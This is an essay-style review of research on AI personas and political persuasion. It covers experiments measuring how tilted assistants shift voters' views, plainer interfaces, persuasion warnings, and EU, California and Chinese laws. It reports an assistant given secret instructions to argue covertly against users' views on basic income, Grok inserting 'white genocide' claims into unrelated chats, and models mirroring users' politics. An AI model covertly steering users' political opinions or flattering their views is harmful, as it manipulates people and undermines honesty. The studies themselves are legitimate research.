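The tilt in these conversations was far stronger than that of a normal product. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested models that had not been given a tilt or told to persuade. Before Joe Biden left the 2024 presidential race, 695 registered voters each discussed his and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. All three models favoured Biden. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his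 lead over Trump in share of voters rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Talking to the models raised Biden's score by 1.5 to 2.3 points compared with a group of 240 people who wrote down their own thoughts instead. No group talked to a balanced model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tilt from the effect of learning about the candidates' policies. The models and the contest are no longer current, but the experiment is still useful because the tilt was unplanned.

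Models with a stronger tilt did not always influence users more. Llama 3 was the most pro-Biden model and moved undecided voters the most, by 7 points, but it moved Trump supporters by only 0.8 points, compared with 3.5 for Claude and 3.3 for GPT-4. Some Trump supporters complained of left-wing bias and became more committed to Trump, which fits the later finding that a model persuades people less when they think it is biased against them. Trust in AI may also have mattered. People who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, while the rest moved 1.0. But Potter and colleagues did not randomize excitement, and people who like AI may differ in other ways.

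### Eight weeks of covert argument

Both experiments required people to discuss politics. In ordinary use, a model that promotes a political view can do so only when the user brings up politics or the model raises it unprompted. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, cites this episode as a blatant example of the behavior it studies in a subtler form.

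The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota first used it for four weeks, for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Those who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the new assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a 5-point scale over the four weeks.

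The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks, from August to September 2026. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. At most once per conversation, it could add a sentence or two if the conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs or taxes. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified assistant, but their final survey included one openly persuasive conversation with a different chatbot. All participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

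The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. To create more opportunities for it to come up, they added an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics to the assistant for all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had seen at least one mention of basic income, although the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

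| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 SD (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical amount of text on basic income | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |

The covert effect on attitudes was barely statistically significant under the one-sided test the researchers had preregistered. The effect on support for a monthly payment was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

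Covert persuasion worked better in an earlier test on the same platform, where people were sure to discuss the topic at length, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the weak result. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one, and by 0.10 SD three weeks later. By the end of the main experiment, the effect was no longer detectable.

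All three groups used an assistant with the same name, manner and instructions, except for the passage on basic income. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of a persona. Every group also had four weeks to get to know the assistant, so the experiment can't show whether familiarity makes people easier to influence. It is useful here because it measured how much persuasion reached people and how strongly it affected them.

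### Exposure multiplied by effect

If people who never encountered the topic did not change their views, the average effect has two parts:

average shift = share exposed × effect on those exposed

Dividing 0.034 by 0.60 gives an effect of about 0.057 SD on those exposed. Velez and colleagues report a slightly higher figure, 0.068 SD (0.000 to 0.136), because they counted as exposed only people for whom the assistant had argued its assigned side. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points.

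The table uses the simpler estimate to show what a persona could change. All the rows except the first are hypothetical.

| Case | Share exposed | Effect on those exposed | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert assistant in the experiment | 60% | 0.057 SD | 0.034 SD |
| Persona makes each exposure 20% more effective | 60% | 0.068 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Persona raises the share exposed by a fifth | 72% | 0.057 SD | 0.041 SD |
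| Everyone exposed | 100% | 0.057 SD | 0.057 SD |

A persona that made each exposure 20 per cent more effective would add only about 0.007 SD to the average effect. Detecting that difference would take roughly 70,000 people per version, even with estimates as precise as this experiment's. Wider exposure alone could raise the average to 0.057 SD at most, because 60 per cent of people already encounter the topic and that share can't exceed 100 per cent.

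That is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so the rarity of the topic explains only part of the gap. The open conversation moved attitudes about 10.6 times as far as the covert assistant did, and exposing everyone would reduce that ratio to about 6.3. The rest must come from differences in what happened once the topic arose. An open conversation contained about four times as much text on basic income, and participants gave their opinions straight afterwards.

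Timing could matter when people use an assistant every day. The covert instructions shifted attitudes by 0.099 SD among participants who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, and by 0.059 SD among those who had one within seven days. Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, but the pattern is consistent with small effects that fade quickly. An assistant that kept returning to a topic might renew the effect without making it larger.

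The experiment gives no clear evidence that the effect grows with repetition. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the topic would arise. The third of participants with the highest predictions had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views did not shift detectably more. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful gain from repetition. Its 95 per cent interval extends to an extra 0.038 SD for each standard deviation of predicted exposure, which is larger than the average effect.

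### How people talk politics with AI

A persona can increase exposure to a political tilt only by leading people into more conversations where politics comes up. Estimates of how common these conversations are depend on how researchers define them and whose conversations they can see.

Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses aggregated data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, taken from three public collections. Zu defined politics broadly to include official documents and public services.

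| Conversations | What counted as political | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, United States, April and May 2026 | Politics and public record as the topic | About 0.5% |
| Claude, United States, one week in September 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| The same week | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Assistant in the eight-week experiment | The 2026 midterms | 0.74% |
| Public ChatGPT services, 2023 to 2025 | At least one message on government or public affairs | 3.3% |
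| Conversations that users shared by public link | The same | 18.7% |

Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic for the September figures. Only about 0.01 per cent of conversations that week asked for a voting recommendation. Publicly shared conversations are a poor guide to private ones, since people tend to share what they think others will find interesting.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. CITP cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. Political use also rises around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimates that a primary increased the share of Claude conversations about politics by about 20 per cent.

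In Zu's data, 64.7 per cent of political messages sought information or an explanation, 13.0 per cent asked for help with writing, 11.8 per cent involved processing documents, and 9.4 per cent were opinions or arguments. Free Systems found that only 3 per cent of political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation. A persona that encourages people to confide in it or debate with it therefore has fewer chances to do so than the total volume of political use suggests.

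Major events can change how users write to assistants about politics. Zu compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump. American users' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while those from users elsewhere showed no similar shift. An agreeable assistant might have stronger views to reinforce at such moments, but Zu studied only what users wrote, not how the models answered.

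### What a persona could change

A persona could make people spend more time with an assistant, discuss different topics with it, or accept more of what it says. There is some evidence for the first effect, because human-like cues led people to write more in an earlier trial. Longer conversations are also more often political. In Zu's largest collection, 2.6 per cent of conversations with one user message included politics, compared with 12.4 per cent of those with eleven or more.

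Conversation length alone could produce this pattern, since each extra message is another chance for politics to come up. If each message had an independent 2.6 per cent chance of being political, about 25 per cent of eleven-message conversations would include politics. The real figure is half that, presumably because people tend to stay on one subject. So a persona that doubled the length of conversations would probably less than double the share that touched on politics.

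The choice of topics could matter more, because people tell a friendly assistant about their lives. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Among these users, 31 per cent consider their chatbot a friend, or about 8 per cent of adult internet users. Half said they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, and 39 per cent said they occasionally tell it things they wouldn't tell other people.

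Private worries lead to some political issues more easily than others. On the platform in the eight-week experiment, 4.5 per cent of conversations were about everyday money or work and 1.8 per cent were about economic problems. Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. An assistant that people tell about their rent and jobs would have many chances to mention rent control or basic income, but few to mention abortion.

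Memory may also affect what people tell an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice daily for five days. People sought advice and shared information differently when the model used their past conversations or survey answers than when it used neither. This was an effect of personalization, however, and the models gave personal advice, not political information.

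Greater acceptance would increase the effect of each exposure. In the eight-week experiment, people who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved 0.060 SD and the others 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Velez and colleagues had tested both models on a separate online sample who had never used the assistant. One conversation about basic income moved those people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with 0.36 SD among people who had spent twelve weeks on the platform. This shows that a model can be highly persuasive without familiarity, but not that familiarity reduces influence, because the samples differed and the platform users' later conversation was with an unfamiliar chatbot.

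Any extra influence from friendship may also be limited to a few users. Suppose a persona makes exposure 20 per cent more effective, but only for the 8 per cent of users who see a chatbot as a friend. If those users are otherwise typical, the average effect across all users rises by just 1.6 per cent.

### One character and many listeners

Concern about tilted assistants rests partly on scale. If 10,000 human advisers each pushed their clients' opinions by 5 points, in a direction decided by a coin toss, most of the pushes would cancel out and the average opinion would typically shift by about 0.05 points. A single model that pushed everyone half a point in the same direction would shift the average ten times as much. Human advisers are not fully independent, since many read the same newspapers and belong to the same parties, but their errors are less concentrated than those of a widely used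 model.

This argument applies to any widely used system, including a search engine, with or without a persona. A persona would strengthen the argument if it made each push more effective or led people to replace several sources with one trusted character. People with AI companions don't necessarily rely on a single character. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 47 per cent regularly used two or more bots or personalities.

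The errors may not all lean the same way. Models gave much more conservative answers to self-described Republicans in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, and ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards each user's party in the Princeton audit. A persona that learns its users' politics might therefore reinforce the existing views of users on both sides, as a sycophantic one could, instead of moving everyone to the left.

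Trust earned on other topics may also carry over to politics. Someone who has relied on an assistant for months to plan meals and fix spreadsheets may give its view of a tax proposal more weight than a stranger's. People become attached to relationship-seeking models, but no published experiment has shown that this attachment makes a political argument more persuasive. Short experiments cannot settle the concern, which is mostly about the long run. In *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* (Petrova, 2025), Katharina Reinecke, one of Fisher's coauthors, asked, "what happens when people interact with them for years?"

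Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that making AI persuasive is easier than getting people's attention or changing a view they already hold. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would not transform campaigning. However, a popular assistant already has its users' attention, so its owner would avoid much of the cost of reaching them.

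The chatbot's owner would have less freedom to be blunt. People who discussed basic income with the overt version rated the chatbot 1.28 SD more biased than people who discussed an unrelated topic. Users rated even the restrained covert version 0.12 SD more biased than the ordinary assistant, and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Outsiders could also catch a company that changed its model's instructions, because the change has to show up in the answers. An audit would find a broad tilt more easily than a slant on one issue, because a broad tilt would affect answers to many questions.

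The evidence for this reassuring view is thin too. The eight-week experiment covered one issue, which the researchers chose because few people had fixed opinions on it. They expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. But a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of just adding a prompt, or bias the sources it searches. Small effects could also decide a very close election. And unlike a covert campaign on one policy, an ordinary tilt can affect every political question a user asks without the model having to change the subject.

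A persona might matter most by making users less likely to leave. The covert assistant's users said they were less willing to keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else while the researchers were paying them. Without payment, some might have switched to a rival, though attachment to a persona could keep such users from leaving. Among people who use AI socially, 24 per cent told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that they would miss these personal conversations a lot, and 36 per cent that they would not miss them at all. An experiment could test whether a persona keeps users by giving two groups the same tilted answers, one from an assistant with a persona and one from an impersonal tool, and leaving both free to switch.

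## Whether less human-like interfaces reduce influence

If attachment to a persona keeps people using a politically biased assistant, a plainer interface might make it easier for them to stop. It might also make the assistant seem less like a friend, or less like something with a mind. Designers and researchers have proposed several such changes, along with warnings that leave the persona unchanged. Each should affect a different step between the model's answer and the user's opinion.

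| Change | Step it should affect | What tests have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Removing "I" and claims of feeling | Perceived agency | Sometimes how human the text seems, often nothing |
| Plainer tone | Warmth and closeness | Mostly users' preferences |
| Personality settings | How strong a persona each user gets | Effects of an assigned persona, not of having a choice |
| Reminders that the speaker is an AI | Belief in a human or a mind | Persuasion, with mostly null results |
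| Warnings about persuasion | Acceptance of one-sided arguments | Political persuasion, with clear reductions |
| Several voices instead of one | Reliance on a single source | Opinion change after talking to groups of AI agents |

### Removing "I" and claims of feeling

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collects ways to make a model's text less human-like. The researchers reviewed 20 papers, then asked 350 people in the United States to edit 700 answers from language models. Two people read each answer, highlighted whatever seemed human and rewrote it. At least one of the two saw something human-like in about 80 per cent of the answers. The most common impression was that the system had feelings or opinions (46 per cent), and 38 per cent of answers suggested a sense of self.

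The resulting list has 28 kinds of edit. Some remove the word "I", expressions of sympathy, or claims to remember a past. Others change the substance of the answer. People cut advice, moral judgements and details that the user hadn't asked for, and they added sources. They also corrected errors, because mistakes seemed human to them. A voter who reads an answer with all these edits gets a different argument about rent control, so testing the edits together would not measure the direct persona effect.

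Edits can also backfire. One participant changed a model's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI" in those years, which still implies that it had a childhood. More importantly for politics, an edit can make an opinion read as a fact, as when someone deleted "I agree that" from a sentence calling Taylor Swift one of the greatest pop artists. Deleting "I think" from Maya's "I think new construction is the part to watch" would likewise remove the only sign that this is a judgement.

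Only five of the 11 earlier papers that proposed such edits tested whether the edits made a system seem less human. *Dehumanizing Machines* does not test its own list. The first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggests that removing a few words may not achieve much. They told participants that they were talking to a chatbot and told the chatbot not to claim human characteristics, yet 68 per cent of participants still rated it as somewhat or completely human-like.

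### Measuring and training a plainer tone

Editing by hand is too slow for a live assistant, so developers need an automatic score. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, built one using GPT-2, an older language model. It compares how probable GPT-2 finds a text when a person is the speaker with how probable it finds the text when a thing is:

HumT = log [P("He said" or "She said" + text) ÷ P("It said" + text)]

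A score of zero means the two are equally probable. "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code below it. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters, so the score mostly reflects the opening of a long political answer.

In answers from language models, a human-like tone correlated positively with how socially close (0.87) and warm (0.45) the wording sounded, and negatively with how high-status it sounded (−0.80). The status result fits poorly with the idea that a persona persuades through credibility, since people tend to see high-status speakers as more competent. But GPT-2 also produced these scores, so they measure the wording, not how users react to it.

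Across five collections of rated answers, people on average preferred the less human-like of two replies to the same question. In one pair, for example, the rejected reply included a claim to be 30 years old. The gap was small, and was largest, at about 4 per cent, in a collection with many questions about values and controversies. The paired replies often came from different models, so people may have preferred the better model rather than the less human-like tone.

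DumT, the second half of the paper's title, is a method for training a model to sound less human-like. The researchers took 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less human-like one and trained a small Llama 3 model to favour such answers. Its tone became less human-like and its overall benchmark score rose, although it did worse on casual chat. When people compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions, they preferred the trained model's on 40 per cent and the original's on 36 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

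Some of these raters said that the plainer answers gave more relevant information in fewer words. That could make a plain assistant more persuasive, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more factual claims changed attitudes more. *HumT DumT* did not measure attitudes. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that varied tone by other means, such as the one on conspiracy beliefs, where a human-like tone made no detectable difference. Researchers could use HumT for a more precise test by rewriting one political argument at several levels of human-likeness, checking that the claims stayed the same, and measuring how much each version changed attitudes.

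### Letting users choose

Some companies let users switch between a warm, friendly tone and a professional or robotic one. Kirk and colleagues warn that these seemingly superficial settings can change whether people see an AI as a tool or a friend. Their trial assigned each persona at random, so it shows the effect of being given a colder assistant rather than choosing one. The users most affected by a friendly persona may be the least likely to turn it off.

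The friendlier models' advantage in engagement shrank with use, so someone who picks a personality after one conversation will probably overestimate how much they will enjoy the friendlier one a month later. A company could make the plain version the default or offer the choice again after a few weeks, but the trial didn't test either option.

### Reminders that the speaker is an AI

AI labels have mostly failed to reduce persuasion, probably because most users don't think the assistant is human in the first place. Explaining what a language model is might do more. Chen, Kim and colleagues (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch either no video or a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated the extent to which the models had each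 of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions.

The companion video led people to attribute more of these capacities to the models, but the machine and tool videos did not have the opposite effect. Marketing may therefore raise perceived agency more easily than a reminder that the model is a machine or tool can lower it. In a second experiment with 604 people, the machine video did make participants less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. Those answers concerned factual questions, and neither experiment measured political opinions.

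### A short warning about persuasion

Users are less likely to know that someone may have told the model to change their mind. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments testing a four-sentence warning that language models can have motives besides accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue.

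In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The model argued against each person's initial view, or for a random side if the person started near the middle. The outcome measure combined four attitude questions with a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. People who had read the warning moved 1.81 points less on a 100-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.89).

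In the second experiment, 1,216 participants each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. A longer version that also disclosed which side the model would argue for reduced it by 3.50 points. The two effects did not differ detectably, so knowing that a model might be one-sided seems to help about as much as knowing which side it will take.

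Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 per cent (36.8 to 59.5). That figure is less certain than its interval suggests. In points, the combined reduction was 2.06, only about a quarter of the 8.42-point average change among people without a warning. The discrepancy probably arises because the averages weight the two experiments and their topics differently.

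As in the experiment with partisan warnings, every group had a persuasive conversation, so the warning may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the averages imply. People were still randomly assigned to get the warning or not, so comparing the two groups gives good evidence that the warning worked.

Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points, which was not statistically significant. People apparently became more careful about these conversations without turning against AI in general. However, the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides. When an AI is accurately correcting a false belief, the same warning might weaken the correction.

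Warnings did not reduce the influence of biased autocomplete, so they may help only in a conversation, where a suspicious user can object. They may also help less in everyday use. Participants read the warning once, just before a model tried to persuade them, whereas people may stop noticing a message that appears every day.

A warning can also reduce influence by more when the persuasion is strong. If a warning halved the effects in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, it would remove 0.18 SD from the effect of the open conversation but only 0.017 SD from the effect of two months of covert argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers.

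Orchinik and Rand did not vary the assistant's persona, so their experiments can't show whether a friendly character would make people forget the warning or a plain one would make it more effective.

### Several voices instead of one

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding personas instead of removing them, so that several characters answer the user at once. The mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher, with controls for how many appear and how much they differ. The same model would typically write all the answers. The aim is to make users compare views rather than accept one polished reply as complete.

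The paper reviews existing literature and proposes a research agenda, but includes no user test. It calls for comparisons with ordinary single-voice assistants and for long-term studies, since nobody knows how many personas are useful or whether people would tire of them. The extra reading could also drive some users away.

In the most relevant experiment that Ghosh and colleagues cite, Song and colleagues found that several AI agents shifted people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. Younger and less educated people changed their opinions more. Ghosh and colleagues see this as a sign that several voices can broaden what users encounter, but pressure to conform would produce the same result. They acknowledge that a biased set of personas could make the problem worse.

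Suppose a voter is undecided on rent control and treats each persona's support as doubling the odds that it is a good policy. Support from four independent personas would raise the voter's confidence from 50 to 94 per cent. But if all four repeat one model's political leaning, they should count as no more than one opinion, which would justify 67 per cent confidence.

### Whether a flat voice meets less resistance

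The main objection to plainer interfaces is that people may see an impersonal voice as objective and argue back less. This would make a plain assistant more persuasive only if users saw it as more neutral than one with a persona and resisted it less as a result. The effect would also have to be larger than any influence the persona added through warmth or social habit.

The link between neutrality and resistance has the best evidence, since telling people that a model favoured the other party made it about a quarter less persuasive. It is less clear whether a plain voice seems more neutral. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek in which people saw chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and were more open to opposing views as a result. But that research compared chatbots with people, not plain chatbots with friendly ones. The vaccine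 experiment by Ballot and colleagues also found that people rated an AI as less neutral than a supposed human.

Yazan and colleagues' Harborview experiment offers the most direct evidence that less human-like assistants may persuade more, since the neutral, untailored assistant persuaded most. But the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant once the analysis included message length and readability, so friendliness may have mattered less than how the text read. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' larger trial, human-like cues changed neither perceived competence nor average trust, which gives little reason to expect that removing them would make an assistant much more convincing.

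Influence probably also depends on how the text is made less human-like. Deleting "I think" can make an opinion look like a fact. Some participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* instead replaced personal opinions with phrases such as "some historians would argue", which are just as impersonal but still show that others may disagree.

### Attachment, disclosure and time

A plain assistant could have less influence overall even if it were slightly more persuasive per answer, because people might use it less. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports part of this argument. After a month, people who used relationship-seeking models scored 5.83 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future than people who used relationship-avoiding ones. The relationship-seeking models also led more people to want the AI more while liking it less, with an estimated one additional such person for every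 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

A plain voice would probably do less to limit what people disclose. Comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all versions, and relationship-seeking raised it by only about 2.5 points. People would therefore tell a cold assistant nearly as much, and a company could still use what they said to tailor political arguments. The trial can't show how much time people would choose to spend talking, because it set the length and frequency of their conversations. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' trial, however, people wrote more to the most human-like chatbot.

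If a less human-like interface made each political conversation 10 per cent more persuasive but led people to have a quarter fewer of them, total influence would fall by 17.5 per cent (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). With the same gain in persuasiveness, total influence would fall only if the number of conversations dropped by more than about 9 per cent. These figures are invented, and researchers have yet to measure both effects for the same interface. The reduction would also disappear if users moved to a friendlier rival with the same political slant, which is one reason to consider rules that apply to every company.

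### What the law requires

The transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design AI systems to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law firm Sidley lists chatbots and voice assistants among the systems covered, with an exemption where it is already obvious that the user is interacting with an AI. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, explains that companies must tell users clearly and no later than the first interaction. William Fry puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

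These duties apply to political content only in some cases. For example, organizations that use AI must tell people when content on matters of public interest is AI-generated and no human has reviewed it. Maya could keep her name, her sympathy and her political tilt as long as users knew that she was an AI, and the experiments on labels suggest that this knowledge would barely reduce her influence. The Act separately classes systems intended to influence voters as high-risk, but a general assistant with an unintended tilt would not obviously qualify.

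California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closer to regulating personas because its definition of a companion chatbot depends partly on them. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the law covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including through "anthropomorphic features" and a lasting relationship. The law excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service.

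Under California's SB 243, an operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, and must also disclose this to users it knows are minors. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) describes the aim, which does not cover political persuasion, as reducing emotional manipulation, particularly in how chatbots respond to talk of suicide and self-harm.

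How far the law covers ordinary assistants depends on how broadly courts read "social needs". A narrow reading could exclude most of the relevant use. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. A bill to amend the law, SB 300, had reached the Assembly's appropriations committee by July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

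China's interim measures on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that they apply to services offering sustained emotional interaction in a human-like manner. The measures limit how models behave and make providers liable for breaches, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

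Unlike the Californian law, the Chinese measures are openly political in part. Their stated aims include protecting national security and the public interest, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The December 2025 draft barred providers from generating content that endangers national security, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) explains. Such a ban controls which political views an AI may express, and could create a bias towards the government's position instead of protecting users from bias. Because the measures apply to emotional interaction, they would probably not cover a plain search summary with the same bias.
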